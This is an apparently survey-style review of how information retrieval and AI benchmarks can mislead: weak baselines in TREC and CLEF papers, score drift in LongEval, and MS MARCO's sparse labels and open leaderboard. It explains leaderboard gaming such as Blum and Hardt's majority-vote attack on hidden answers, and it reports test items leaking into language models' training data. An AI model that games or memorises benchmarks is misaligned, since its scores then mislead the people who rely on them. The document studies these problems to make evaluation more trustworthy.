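classum also led by 0.050 in English, by 0.052 in Spanish and by 0.061 in a cross-lingual test, where systems matched English vacancies to Spanish résumés. This makes a fluke of one language or one translation unlikely. But if classum happened to suit these 40 vacancies, it would have led in all three tests for the same reason. The most reasonable conclusion is that classum was probably better than QTPride on vacancies of this kind, by an amount that could be anywhere from very little to about 0.1.

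The data do not support ranking the next three teams. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the gap between second and fourth place is slightly smaller than one standard error. In the cross-lingual test, QTPride fell to fourth, behind bipboopbipboop and Skillberg.app, with the three scores within 0.008 of each other.

The first edition had more queries but a smaller gap between the top two teams. AlexU-NLP beat TechWolf by 0.017, on 116 English test queries and larger Spanish and German sets that included several gendered forms of some titles. If we count these as 116 separate jobs and keep the same standard deviation, the lead is about twice its standard error when the two teams' scores have a correlation of 0.9, and 1.2 times when the correlation is 0.7. AlexU-NLP's first place is therefore less secure than classum's, unless its scores were very closely correlated with TechWolf's.

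The organisers could replace most of these assumptions with data they already hold. The average precision of every run on each vacancy, 40 numbers per run in each language, would give the actual correlations and allow paired tests. A list of all test runs, marking the one each team chose as its main run before scoring, would show how much any team gained from making several attempts.

More vacancies would also help, but judging them would take a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.014, the organisers would need about 340 vacancies at a correlation of 0.9 and about 1,000 at 0.7. Since experts judge all 476 résumés for each vacancy, adding 300 vacancies would take 142,800 judgments in English alone, far more than NIST's assessors made for TREC-8. Marking statistically tied teams as tied in the results table would take almost no extra work.

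## After the campaign: whether results on TREC and CLEF data hold up

Once a campaign ends, its test collection stays in use, often for decades. Researchers who try a new method on it choose their own baseline and already have the correct answers. If their published gains build on one another, the best score on a collection should rise over the years, and anyone can check whether it does.

### Ten years of published gains

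Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) made this check for TREC's ad hoc, Web, Terabyte and Robust collections in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*. They searched eleven years of papers from SIGIR, the main information retrieval conference, and five years from CIKM, a related conference. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues on the same survey, counts 108 papers, 90 of them about improving the quality of search results.

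One study compared the baseline and new-method scores in published papers with the scores of the runs that teams had originally submitted to TREC. Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but ad hoc scores in 2008 were no higher than in 1998. Many baselines scored below the median original run. Only three papers reported an ad hoc score higher than that of the best automatic run (one made without human help).

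The original teams also had a harder job because they submitted blind. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the best of many runs is partly due to luck, but they were still surprised that so few papers beat it after a decade of reported gains. Terrier, a free search program, did better than most of the new methods using a standard ranking formula and query expansion. It scored a MAP of 0.248 on the TREC-7 collection, and only four of the results published since its 2005 release were higher.

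The problem was usually hard to notice because the 108 papers used 83 different test collections, which their authors had made by splitting or combining 11 original ones, so a reader often had no earlier score to compare with. The survey could still detect progress where it existed. Published scores kept improving on a 2003 TREC task that asked for the main web pages on a broad subject.

In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) accept that weak baselines were common but dispute the conclusion that search had stopped improving. A TREC topic has a title of a few words, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative. The best TREC runs commonly used all three parts, while many later papers used only the title, which gives a system less information. When Kharazmi and colleagues redrew the main graphs with title-only results, published papers had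 beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and on some collections most papers had beaten it. The same objection applies to the Terrier score, which used both titles and descriptions.

Both sides therefore agree about the baselines but disagree about how flat the trend was. The survey is good evidence that a reader in 2008 could not tell from a reported gain whether a method improved on the best search systems of the time, but weaker evidence that nobody had built a better system.

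### Why gains over a weak baseline do not accumulate

Suppose a query about car safety has four relevant documents. Two contain the word "car" and two use only "automobile". A weak baseline matches exact words, so it ranks the first two documents at the top and misses the others. Three papers each add one technique to this baseline. Paper A adds synonyms from a dictionary to the query, paper B adds words from the top results of a first search, and paper C uses a neural model to match words with similar meanings. Each technique finds the same one of the two missing documents and puts it at rank 3.

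| System | Relevant documents found | Average precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | |
| Weak baseline with A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weak baseline with B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weak baseline with C | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weak baseline with A, B and C | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Best system from the original campaign | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | |
| Best system with A, B or C | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |

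All three papers truthfully report a 50% improvement. The combined system scores 0.75, which the best system had already reached before any of the papers appeared. If the gains added up, it would score 1.25, which is impossible. Each gain could also pass a significance test if it occurred on most queries, because the test only compares the new system with the baseline in the paper.

Researchers call a gain additive if it remains when the technique is added to a stronger system. Armstrong and colleagues tested common techniques, such as stemming and query expansion, inside one search engine and found that the gains were additive on average but not always.

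Kharazmi and colleagues got a worse result with newer techniques for diversification, which reorders a list so that it covers several aspects of a query. They applied nine versions to 71 runs from TREC's Web track, which they grouped by original score as weak, medium or strong. One technique, xQuAD, using TREC's own list of each query's subtopics, significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak runs and 25 of the 42 medium runs, but only one of the 10 strong runs. A variant that took subtopics from a web directory significantly improved four weak runs and made eight strong runs significantly worse.

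The strong runs still had room to improve. A perfect reordering of each run's top 100 documents scored on average 24% higher than the diversified runs, for strong and weak runs alike. Kharazmi and colleagues suggest that early techniques were powerful enough to help almost any system, while newer ones need stricter tests because they are more complex and make smaller differences. They also found seven SIGIR papers on diversification from 2010 to 2012 that used this track's data, and none had a baseline in the strong group.

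Publishing habits help explain why authors chose such baselines. Lin (2018), an opinion piece in the field's newsletter, contrasts information retrieval with language processing, where authors usually copy the table of earlier results into a new paper and add a row, so readers see at once whether the new method beats the old ones. Authors in information retrieval could choose which earlier results to compare against. Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of runs, called EvaluatIR, to make fuller comparison easy, but conceded that it could hurt its users, because few new methods seemed able to compete with established systems and reviewers might reject papers that admitted this.

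### Robust04 before and after language models

Lin mainly criticised the neural rankers of the time, which he suspected of beating only weak baselines. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, using Robust04, the collection from TREC's 2004 Robust track. They reviewed 130 papers published from 2005 onwards and could extract average precision scores from 109, of which 18 used neural rankers.

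They compared each paper's results with three reference scores. The best run submitted in 2004 had a MAP of 0.333, and the median run that used only topic titles had 0.258. They got the third score by running RM3 with its default settings. RM3 is a query expansion method that adds words from the top results of a first search to the query and searches again.

| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
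|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median TREC run | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the median TREC run | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |
| Best result above the best TREC run | 6 (6%) | 0 |

The highest score in any paper was 0.3686, in a 2009 paper on merging the rankings of several systems. Some of the 109 papers were about speed or theory and didn't aim for a high score, so the table overstates how many authors tried for one and failed. But this can't explain why papers that did claim a gain had weak baselines.

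Yang and colleagues then added five neural rankers to a well-tuned baseline of BM25 with RM3. The baseline scored 0.3033, which already beat 86 of the 109 papers. Only one of the five rankers, DRMM, improved it significantly, to 0.3152. In its original paper, DRMM had raised a baseline of 0.255 to 0.279. Its gain shrank from 0.024 to 0.012 on the stronger baseline, a case of partial additivity. The researchers used one toolkit's versions of the models and trained them only on TREC's judgments. They suggest that there were too few judgments to teach a model which words have similar meanings.

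Language models removed that limit because they learn about word meanings from huge amounts of ordinary text before they are trained on any relevance judgments. Yang and colleagues mention an early example, a 2019 ranker called CEDR that used Google's language model BERT. It reached an NDCG of 0.5381 over the top 20 results, compared with 0.4718 for DRMM on the strong baseline and 0.4514 for the baseline alone. By the end of 2019, rankers built on BERT had also reached the 2009 record for average precision, and Lin published a recantation.

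The 2019 findings about neural rankers therefore describe an earlier generation of models, which learned from a few hundred topics. The problem with baselines does not depend on the technology, though. A gain over plain BM25 today does not show whether the method would improve a ranker that already uses a language model.

### LongEval: the same systems on later data

A real gain on one collection can also disappear on the next. CENTRE, a lab that CLEF held in 2018 and 2019, addressed this by asking teams to repeat selected results from earlier campaigns, but few teams took part. In LongEval, which began in 2023, teams build a system once, and the organisers score its output on several snapshots of a search engine's documents and queries, taken months apart.

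The 2025 LongEval web task used monthly snapshots from the French search engine Qwant. Teams trained on data from June 2022 to February 2023 and submitted results for March to August 2023. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 runs for this task and 23 for a new one on scientific papers, from 19 teams. A statistical model derived the relevance labels from clicks.

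Scores held up well from March to May, and almost half the systems improved slightly. By August nearly all had fallen. The table shows NDCG over the top ten results for three leading systems and plain BM25:

| System | March | May | August | Lead over BM25, March | Lead over BM25, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACOON (run1) | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Organisers' click-history baseline | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | 0.247 | 0.120 |
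| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | 0.205 | 0.127 |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | | |

BM25 does not learn from past clicks, so its 10% drop suggests the August snapshot was harder or its judgments less complete. Raw drops therefore reflect both changes in the data and weaknesses in the systems. To separate the two, the organisers use the effect ratio, a measure from reproducibility research that divides a system's later lead over BM25 by its earlier lead. A ratio of 1 means the lead stayed the same. From March to August, the ratio was 0.44 for RACOON and 0.63 for RISE.

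The click-history baseline moves up documents that earlier users clicked for the same query, and RACOON also used judgments from earlier months. Both systems lost more than half their lead, probably because such information goes out of date. The later snapshots shared fewer documents with the earlier ones. But old clicks were still useful in August, since both systems stayed far ahead of BM25. The click-history baseline came first that month when the organisers standardised scores query by query.

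The order of the systems changed much less than their scores. Kendall's tau was 0.930 between the March and May rankings and 0.893 between the March and August rankings. Even so, RISE overtook both RACOON and the click-history baseline at the top of the ranking.

In the scientific task the ranking was much less stable. Its two snapshots were only about a month apart, but tau was 0.500, so roughly a quarter of all pairs of systems swapped order. A full-text BM25 run by the team Academy Retrievals scored 0.102 on the first snapshot, behind a rival's 0.161, and led the second with 0.292. The first snapshot's scores came from only 99 queries, which makes a chance reversal more likely.

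For the 2026 edition, CLEF's *LongEval* page announced a focus on scholarly search. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, give the official scores of their own runs and two baselines on three snapshots from 2025:

| System | March to May | June to August | September to November | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text BM25 with publication dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 37% |
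| Full-text BM25 | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 45% |
| BM25 on titles and abstracts (baseline) | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 48% |
| Qwen3 neural model (baseline) | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 | 45% |

These drops are far larger than BM25's in 2025, but the four systems stayed in the same order for three quarters of a year. Because each snapshot is a different test collection, the order is better evidence of quality than the fall in scores. The table covers only one team's entries, so it doesn't show whether ranks changed across the lab. Wu and Yang report no significance tests, and full-text BM25 led the baseline by only 0.005 on the first snapshot.

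Stability is also a different quality from a high score. The lab's plan for the 2025 edition, also called *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), reports that in 2024 rankings by score agreed well between two test dates, but rankings by size of drop did not. A system whose score changed little over one interval could change a lot over the next. Cancellieri and colleagues add that no team in 2025 built its system specifically to be stable. A buyer who wants a search engine to last can use LongEval to find systems that stay near the top, but has less reason to trust a ranking by smallest drop.

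### Collecting software as well as output

Wu and Yang's paper also shows how little can be learned about a system from its output file. Adding publication dates improved their full-text BM25 in the official results, but a similar addition cut its score from 0.3302 to 0.0088 in their development tests. They blame badly set weights that let recent but barely relevant papers reach the top of the ranking. Another researcher who followed the description could easily build the version that fails, and Wu and Yang had not yet packaged their software for release.

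Teams can upload the program itself to TIRA, a platform that LongEval and other labs use, and the organisers run it on the test data. TIREx, which builds on TIRA, does the same for search experiments across many test collections. Because the software is stored, organisers can run an old system on new data, as the SMART group did with its frozen versions at TREC, and can add it to a later paper's comparison as a strong baseline.

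The method works only if teams use it, and in 2025 LongEval let them submit runs, software or both. The descriptions submitted with the runs listed 22 code repositories, 10 of them public. Uploaded software is still hard to preserve if it calls a commercial language model. Several teams used Gemini or GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite or expand queries, and their programs will stop working as before when the company changes or withdraws the model. Storing the rewritten queries would preserve the results on the old queries, but the system still could not process new ones.

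### Reviewing papers without their results

CLEF has also tried to change what gets published. Its annual conference reviews research papers in two stages, a procedure that grew out of a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. For the 2026 conference, CLEF's *Call for Papers* asked authors to submit two versions of each paper. The first contains the research question, method and datasets, but no mention of results. Three reviewers judge its originality, clarity and soundness, and they read the complete version only if the first passes. Their decision may not depend on whether the method beat a baseline, and CLEF explicitly welcomes failed experiments.

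Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues give three aims: to avoid accepting papers just because they improve on a baseline, to make sure the methods are sound, and to stop authors from fitting their research questions to results they already have. The procedure suits the first two aims best, because a reviewer who sees no scores has to judge the experiment itself, including whether the planned baseline is strong enough. It protects less against the third problem. Authors submit both versions and have usually finished the experiments by then, so they can still choose which experiments to write up and phrase the question to match the outcome.

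There is little evidence of an effect. CLEF 2025 received 14 papers and accepted six under this procedure, and the report on the conference gives no comparison with earlier years. Researchers could repeat Armstrong's survey on CLEF papers from before and after the change, counting how many used strong baselines and how many reported negative results. At six papers a year, they would need a long time to see a difference. The review also covers only conference papers, not the labs' working notes, which had 392 papers in 2025 describing the systems that teams entered.

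## MS MARCO: a leaderboard that stays open

In a yearly campaign, every team submits before anyone sees a score. A leaderboard can take entries all year and publish each score within days, so later teams know how earlier ones did. The best-known example in information retrieval uses MS MARCO, the Bing data behind TREC's Deep Learning track. Microsoft opened a leaderboard for ranking passages in late 2018 and one for ranking whole web pages in August 2020. Lin, Campos and colleagues, who ran both leaderboards, compare a campaign to a game in which all players move at once, and a leaderboard to one in which they take turns (*Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, 2022).

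An open leaderboard speeds up research because teams can build on each other's results without waiting for the next campaign. A ranker built on the language model BERT appeared on the passage leaderboard in January 2019, about two months after the leaderboard opened, and other teams could build on it immediately. But every published score also reveals a little about the hidden answers, and these leaks can add up over several years.

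### One recorded answer per query

The passage task has 8.8 million passages, about 503,000 training queries and 6,980 development queries with public answers. The 6,837 test queries are also public, but Microsoft withholds their answers. The document task has 3.2 million web pages and 5,793 test queries.

Unlike TREC-8, which has 50 deeply judged topics, MS MARCO has thousands of queries with sparse relevance labels, usually only one known answer per query. In the passage development set, 94% of queries have a single known relevant passage and none has more than four.

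*Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) describes how the labels were made. Bing retrieved pages for a question, and software extracted ten passages from them. An assessor saw the ten together and marked one, or occasionally more, that contained an answer. Assessors were not asked to find every answer or the best one. For the document task, the organisers assumed that a page containing the marked passage was relevant.

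With one correct item per query, a natural score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct item. The official score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over all queries. A query scores zero if the recorded answer is missing from the top 10 passages or the top 100 documents. A system that places the answer at ranks 1, 2 and 5 on three queries and misses it on a fourth has an MRR of (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.425. The best passage systems of late 2020 scored about the same, up from 0.167 for the first baseline in November 2018.

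### Whether a new record means a better system

Lin, Campos and colleagues (2021), in *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?*, tested the ten runs that took first place in turn on the document leaderboard between August 2020 and mid-February 2021. They compared each later run with the first, using three significance tests. The fifth run, 0.024 ahead of the first, was the earliest with a significant gain. The tenth was 0.052 ahead of the first, which was clearly significant. Its 0.011 lead over the ninth was not significant on two of the three tests, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

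The researchers were surprised that more than 5,000 queries were not enough to confirm smaller gains. Part of the reason is that reciprocal rank varies a lot, since moving an answer from rank 1 to rank 2 halves the score for that query. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.0075 for the gap between two runs, so a lead must reach about 0.015 to be significant on its own. None of the nine steps from one record to the next was that large, although the leaderboard showed real progress over the six months.

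Lin and colleagues put more weight on a second reason, which is that MRR combines finding the right page for more queries with ranking it higher. On 69% of the queries, both of the last two record holders found the right page in their top 100, and the older run ranked it slightly higher, at an average of 5.2 against 5.8. The newer run won because it alone found the page on 17% of queries, while the older run alone found it on 12%. Users might prefer the older run if they look only at the first few results and the newer one if they read further.

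### When people preferred the system's answer

A higher MRR is an improvement only if the recorded answer should rank first. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested this on all 6,980 development queries, using a neural ranking system from 2019 that had fallen to 30th on the leaderboard. The system ranked the recorded answer first for only 27% of queries. For the other 5,112, crowd workers compared the system's top passage with the recorded answer and chose the system's passage as the better answer 58.6% of the time.

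As a check, the researchers took the queries where the system had ranked the recorded answer first and paired that answer with the passage ranked second. Workers preferred the recorded answer in 66% of cases, so their choices were noisy but not random. Some disagreements came from ambiguous questions. For "what is ladder move", the recorded answer was about careers, while workers preferred a passage about an instruction in industrial control software.

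Arabzadeh and colleagues call such a system "better than perfect", because searchers would choose its first result more often than that of an imaginary system with an MRR of 1. The leaderboard penalises it, because a system that ranks a better passage first and the recorded answer second scores 0.5 for that query instead of 1.

The researchers then rebuilt the answer key for 500 queries. They took the top passage from each of several leading runs, added the recorded answer, and had workers compare the passages in pairs until one won. A system that always ranked the old recorded answer first would score 0.332 on the new key, while the runs that had supplied passages scored between 0.47 and 0.58. The new key favours those runs, because its answers could come only from their passages and the recorded answers. However, three of the runs also beat the recorded answers directly, by margins that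 were still statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The order at the top changed too. The third-place run on the leaderboard, the highest-ranked one the researchers could obtain, scored 0.507 on the new key, while the fifth-place run scored 0.583 and the 30th-place run scored 0.546. Chance explains some of this reshuffling, since 500 queries are too few to separate close runs. But the experiment gives good reason to doubt that small gains at the top of the passage leaderboard meant better answers for searchers. Arabzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping one best known answer per query and replacing it whenever people prefer a new one.

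### How published scores reveal hidden answers

A single query can change the passage MRR by at most 1/6,837, or 0.00015, and the leaderboard shows only three decimal places, so it is hard to work out the answers one at a time from the scores. StanceEval's organisers removed entries for this kind of probing. The document leaderboard's scoring script also distorts the published scores slightly, without changing the ranking, to make the answers harder to reconstruct.

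Teams can learn much more by choosing between whole systems. Suppose a team submits a system, changes one component, and keeps the change only if the score rises. After many rounds it has kept some changes that help on any query and some that happen to suit these test queries. Several teams can do this together without meaning to. If the leading group shares its code, a second group can rerun it with a different random starting point and sometimes get a higher score by luck. A third group then builds on that version. Lin and colleagues concluded in 2022 that sharing code, which they otherwise encourage, could undermine a popular leaderboard.

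In an extreme case, a team can climb with no knowledge of the task. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The team submits random guesses, keeps those that score above half, and takes a majority vote of them for each question. In this small example, the public leaderboard uses five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
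| Hidden answer | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Guess 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 3 of 5 |
| Guess 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 of 5 |
| Guess 3 | no | no | yes | no | no | 3 of 5 |
| Majority vote | yes | no | yes | no | no | 4 of 5 |

Each guess that scored 3 out of 5 matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. The example is lucky, since a vote of three such guesses gets about 65% right on average. On new questions the same method would still get only half right, because the scores contain no information about them.

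The advantage grows with the number of submissions. With 4,000 public questions, a majority vote built from 500 random submissions would score about 58%, although its true accuracy would still be 50%. Random guessing would not work on MS MARCO, where each query has millions of possible answers. But the same selection effect occurs when a team merges the leaderboard's best runs, because luck on the test queries has slightly raised each run's score.

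### The organisers' rules

The MS MARCO organisers introduced most of their rules after problems arose. They now ask each team to submit at most two runs in any 30 days and to avoid runs that differ only in minor settings. At that rate, a single team would need about 20 years to make 500 submissions.

Some organisations submitted under vague names or from throwaway accounts, and revealed their identity only if the score was good. The organisers now require every team to identify itself, but can hide its name for up to nine months while a paper is under anonymous review. Teams also encrypt their runs so that rivals cannot search the best ones for clues to the answers. TREC can publish its runs because its official tables are already closed, but MS MARCO keeps adding new runs to the same table.

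Many entries on the passage leaderboard predate the rules. By April 2022 it had received 161 submissions, only 35 of them through the new system. Earlier entries had arrived by email, and the organisers can no longer identify some of the teams or find some of the runs.

Lin and colleagues saw no alarming sign of overfitting, meaning scores that are high only because systems have adapted to the test data, but their evidence is limited. They cite an analysis in which the ranking stayed stable when the test queries were repeatedly resampled at random. Every sample came from the same queries, though, so a system adapted to them would keep its advantage. They also compared test scores with development scores. The test scores were mostly lower, and on the document task the gap had widened moderately, which may mean that teams had overfitted to the development set. Overfitting to the test set would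 raise the test scores and could narrow the gap.

New queries are a better check, and the organisers tried them in *MS MARCO* (2021), a paper defending the data. According to Arabzadeh and colleagues' summary, the leaderboard's top run ranked lower when compared with TREC runs on a separate set of queries with full TREC judgments. This does not prove overfitting, because some TREC teams may have trained on earlier TREC judgments. The organisers also considered replacing the test queries every quarter to combine quick feedback with fresh data, but they had not done so by 2022.

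### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to use the same holdout, the data kept back for testing, many times. When a researcher tests a model, a program compares its score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns only the training score, which the researcher already knew. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise.

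For example, a model that scores 0.80 in training and 0.79 on the holdout gets back 0.80, while one that scores 0.90 in training and 0.80 on the holdout gets back about 0.80. The holdout therefore reveals information mainly when a model has overfitted to the training data. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a holdout can safely answer grows in proportion to its size if each question depends on earlier answers, but with the square of its size under this method.

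Blum and Hardt adapted the idea to leaderboards. Their rule, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. With a margin of 0.01, four submissions would look like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.712 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.709 | 0.71 |

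The team cannot tell whether its second submission was slightly better or much worse than the first. This defeats the majority vote, because a team guessing at random rarely beats its own best score by the margin, so it cannot tell which of its other guesses were good. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can make the possible error ten times as large under ordinary scoring, but increases the worst-case error by at most about a quarter under the Ladder.

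Blum and Hardt also wrote a version of the rule that sets the margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the ranking barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the trial shows that the rule does little harm, but it can't show how much the rule reduces overfitting.

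*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a leaderboard using the Ladder can still overfit severely if the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so organisers would still need rules on how many accounts each participant may have. The Ladder also hides small real gains. If MS MARCO had applied it to first place on the document leaderboard with a margin of one standard error, about half of the nine later records would not have appeared.

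### Why overfitting was rare on Kaggle

Years of repeated testing often do only small damage to a test set, though theory suggests they should ruin it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle contestants see their score on a public part of the test data during the contest, and a private part decides the final ranking. A system that had adapted to the public part should do worse on the private part.

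In most competitions the two scores were very close. The gap was slightly larger among the top submissions, but usually less than one percentage point of accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on resubmission make results more reliable.

This depends on how the organisers built the test. In most of the outlying competitions, they had either not split the data at random or used a tiny test set. One contest on brain recordings split the data by person, with seven people in the test set, so the two parts differed from the start. Two others had test sets of 500 and 418 examples.

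It also depends on how contestants behave. Blum and Hardt point out that teams using the public score only to confirm a clear improvement are effectively following the Ladder on their own. By contrast, *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the leader on the public board of a 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson had repeatedly adjusted its settings to raise its public score, and finished eighth.

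MS MARCO meets some of these conditions, with large test sets and a stricter submission limit than most. But Kaggle contestants know that a second, hidden score will decide the result, so they gain nothing by fitting the public one. On the MS MARCO leaderboards, the published test score is the result, and teams cite it in papers. The leaderboards have also run for years, with each team learning from the others. The Kaggle study is therefore evidence against serious overfitting on MS MARCO, but does not rule it out.

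The study also cannot address the problem that Arabzadeh and colleagues found, because Kaggle's public and private answers come from the same source. A system that had learned the labellers' habits would do well on both. For MS MARCO, the quality of the recorded answers is probably a larger problem than the repeated use of the test set.

### Retrieval leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

The MS MARCO leaderboards are still nominally open. In 2025, Microsoft still explained on its page how to submit runs and stated that the test answers were secret. But the passage leaderboard seems to be inactive. In April 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, showed no changes to the leaderboard's submission archive since April 2023.

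MS MARCO is now more important as training data, which complicates its use as a test. *Granite Embedding Models* (2025), IBM's paper on its Granite search models, gave a separate average that left out MS MARCO because rival models had trained on it and IBM's had not. Training on the public part is legitimate, but the score then shows how well a model does on familiar kinds of question and is weaker evidence of how it would do on a new subject.

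Much of the competition has moved to the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public leaderboard for embedding models. For retrieval, MTEB relied on BEIR, which combines existing datasets, including MS MARCO, to test systems on subjects they had not trained on. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that developers now routinely train on BEIR's datasets, and that MTEB lists more than 400 models with only marginal differences between them.

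MTEB's answers are public, so a team can score its model as often as it likes. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, stephantul points out that a team can use these repeated scores to tune its model to MTEB without training on any of its data. For this reason, *Evaluation with MTEB*, the manual for the widely used software library Sentence Transformers, tells developers not to use the benchmark during training.

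In October 2025 MTEB's maintainers and their partners responded with the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB). According to *Introducing RTEB*, some of its datasets are fully public and others are private. To test a model on the private datasets, a developer provides the model and the maintainers run it. Unlike MS MARCO's test queries, which are public, the queries in these datasets are secret, so developers cannot study them or tune by hand for them. A model that does much better on the public datasets than on the private ones has probably adapted to the public ones.

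According to *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026), RTEB is now the centre of MTEB's retrieval section. RTEB's private half makes extra work for the maintainers, outsiders cannot check its labels, and repeated scoring on it could still leak information. Papers may also leave it out. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), for example, reports results only on RTEB's 16 open datasets, which lack the protection of private data. In InfoQ (2025), Tom Aarsen, one of RTEB's authors, advises people with suitable data to run their own tests.

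Test questions can also reach a model before its developers start work on retrieval, because many embedding models and rerankers begin as general language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked questions in four public language models, using 20 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the item's full question and answer when neither was in the input.

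Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including one with its original typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked problems anyway, but it shows how much of ERNIE's lead could have come from memory.

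The study did not include retrieval tests. MS MARCO's hidden answers give some protection against this kind of leak, because a model cannot memorise unpublished answers. But the development answers are public, as are those for most of MTEB, so the language model inside a retrieval system could have memorised them without the system's developers knowing.

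## AssetOpsBench and Chatbot Arena: leaderboards for AI agents and chatbots

Rankings of AI agents and chatbots get far more public attention than search campaigns, but small test sets and repeated attempts distort both in the same ways. The AssetOpsBench challenge of 2025 resembled a shared evaluation campaign, with a deadline, a limit on attempts and a hidden test. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote, accepts new models all year and sets no fixed limit on how many versions a company may test.

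### Two tracks and one base model

AssetOpsBench tests how well AI agents handle the upkeep of industrial equipment. These agents are programs in which a language model plans steps and uses software tools. In autumn 2025 the benchmark's developers, mostly at IBM, ran a challenge on it for CODS, a data science conference in India. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analysed what the rankings had measured.

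Each scenario is a request, such as listing the faults that a particular chiller's temperature sensors could detect. Four specialist agents handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and maintenance orders. In the planning track, teams rewrote the prompt the model uses to assign tasks to these agents, and the organisers' software carried out the plan. In the execution track, the plan was fixed, and teams wrote the code that runs the steps, passes results between agents and recovers from errors.

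Every submission used LLaMA-3-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The ranking therefore compares prompts and code built around one older model, and a buyer can't use it to find out which language model makes the best agent.

Teams worked from 21 September to 13 November 2025 against 11 development scenarios. They saw their scores and a report on the types of failure, but not the wording of the requests. An LLM judge marked each scenario as completed or not, so each was worth about 9.09 points out of 100. The organisers then ran each team's best public submission in each track on 11 hidden scenarios.

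| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered teams | 149 |
| People listed on the registration forms | 349 |
| Submission attempts in the server log | 300 |
| Attempts that finished | 234 |
| Teams with a non-zero public score | 24 |
| Fully ranked teams | 11 |

A team needed valid scores in both tracks to be ranked, and only 7% of the registered teams did this. Of the 66 attempts that did not finish, 53 failed the platform's checks, nine were cancelled, and four were still running at the close.

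Patel and colleagues define each of these counts and distinguish between them, which most of the CLEF overviews do not. For example, they count each row in the server log as an attempt and do not count the 331 code files they studied. But when they compare the challenge with others, they use the website's public total of 507 submissions, which includes uploads after the deadline. That total is more than two thirds higher than the number of attempts made during the challenge.

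More than half the teams listed several usernames, and four of the 11 ranked teams used different accounts for the two tracks, so the organisers had to match accounts to teams by hand. Each team was allowed 50 attempts, but a team with two accounts could exceed that limit if the website counted attempts by account. The limit probably mattered little, since the 25 teams in the log averaged 12 attempts each.

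### What 13 teams can establish

If the public score measured how good an agent is, teams that did well on the first 11 scenarios should also have done well on the hidden 11. Patel and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The last row of the table adds an approximate 95% interval for the correlation, calculated from its value and the number of teams.

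| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Correlation of public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

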